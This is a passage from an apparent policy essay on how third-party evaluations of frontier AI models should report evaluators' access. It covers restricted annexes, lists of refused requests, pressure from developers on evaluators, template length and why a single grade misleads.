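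More sensitive details can go into a restricted annex. Similarly, under STREAM, a company that leaves out a detail to protect sensitive information can still get credit if a third party attests to it. Reed and colleagues suggest using the same method for elicitation. The company would give the full details to an independent organisation, which would publicly confirm that the work followed good practice.

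Whoever holds an annex has some power over the evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists confidentiality agreements, limits on copies, and rules for storing evaluators' notes or placing them with a third party. It also warns that an evaluation may lose credibility if the developer has too much control over the notes. An annex stored only on the developer's computers is therefore a poor safeguard, since the developer could later refuse access to the evidence behind a finding it disliked.

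Annexes also don't help readers who can't see them, so they don't resolve Cotra's objection to opaque judgement. The public has to trust the few people who can read the annex instead of trusting the company. The public page still has to mark every conclusion that depends on the annex.

A company may also have a less respectable motive for secrecy, since a list of refused requests looks bad. Evaluators who hope to be invited back may then keep the list short. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with future access as a form of pressure, and an access statement can't remove that pressure either. It would help if the contract required a list of refusals from the start, because reporting a refusal would then be routine and omitting one would be a breach. Companies would also have a fair chance to explain their refusals. "We had no staff free to supervise this" differs from "we consider this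 too dangerous to share", and if five evaluators in a row got the first answer, a regulator could reasonably tell the company to hire supervisory staff.

### Do long forms go unfilled?

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) presents a short template for reporting test results, filled in for three models from what the developers had published. The card for one of them, Qwen3-4B-Base, names no metric for six of the eleven ability scores and has "N.A." in every cell under safety tests and outside risk assessments.

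AEF-1 is about 19 pages long. Bak-Coleman points out that the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one page. The comparison is slightly unfair because AEF-1 also covers other operating conditions, but an evaluator with a week before release is much more likely to complete one page than 19.

Dhar and colleagues want reports to be easy to write as well as read. They recommend templates with notes and completed examples, and software that drafts entries from existing documents for the evaluators to check. Software would be good at copying token limits from a log, but much less useful for reporting refused requests, which may be recorded only in someone's email.

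A smaller problem with their cards is that "N.A." sometimes means that a score doesn't belong in a column, because the developer prompted the model differently, and sometimes that nobody could find the information. An access statement should distinguish such cases by using "none" if there was nothing to report, "withheld" if the evaluators can't disclose it, and an empty cell if they haven't answered. Even "requests refused: withheld" is informative, perhaps more so than "requests refused: none".

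A fixed form can also be too rigid. ISED links to a CAISI report template and considers such templates useful, but warns that overly strict standards may encourage gaming or hold back new methods. A discussion described by UK AISI left open how flexible a template should be. A sensible compromise would be to fix the eleven fields but let evaluators answer in ordinary prose. A review of documents would then have a short entry under "budget", while a test of hacking ability might need a paragraph.

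### Why not give each evaluation a single grade?

Scales such as AL1 to AL3 are appealing because a grade is quick to read and easy to write into a contract or a law. But two evaluations with the same grade can have different weaknesses.

STREAM found that, for their versions of the virology test, the Gemini 2.5 Pro report gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while the o3 and Claude Opus 4 reports gave the experts' scores but no confidence intervals. A simple count of the criteria would take off one point for either omission. But without the experts' scores, readers can't tell how dangerous the model's score is, and without confidence intervals, they can't tell how precise it is.

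One missing kind of access can decide whether an evaluation is relevant at all. Two teams might evaluate a model whose developer plans to publish the weights. The first team has ten weeks, full internal documents and freedom to publish, but can't fine-tune the model. The second has three weeks and few documents, but can fine-tune it. Most grading schemes that add up points would favour the first team. For this model, though, the second team's null result is worth more, because the first team never tested what fine-tuning would bring out.

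Regulators who need a clear threshold can set a minimum for each field, depending on the threat. They could require that evaluators get fine-tuning access before a company publishes a model's weights. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, they could require that evaluators test it with the exact filters customers will face and have enough time to build a serious attack. The company would then know what it had to provide, and an evaluation that missed any minimum would fail, however well it did on the other fields.
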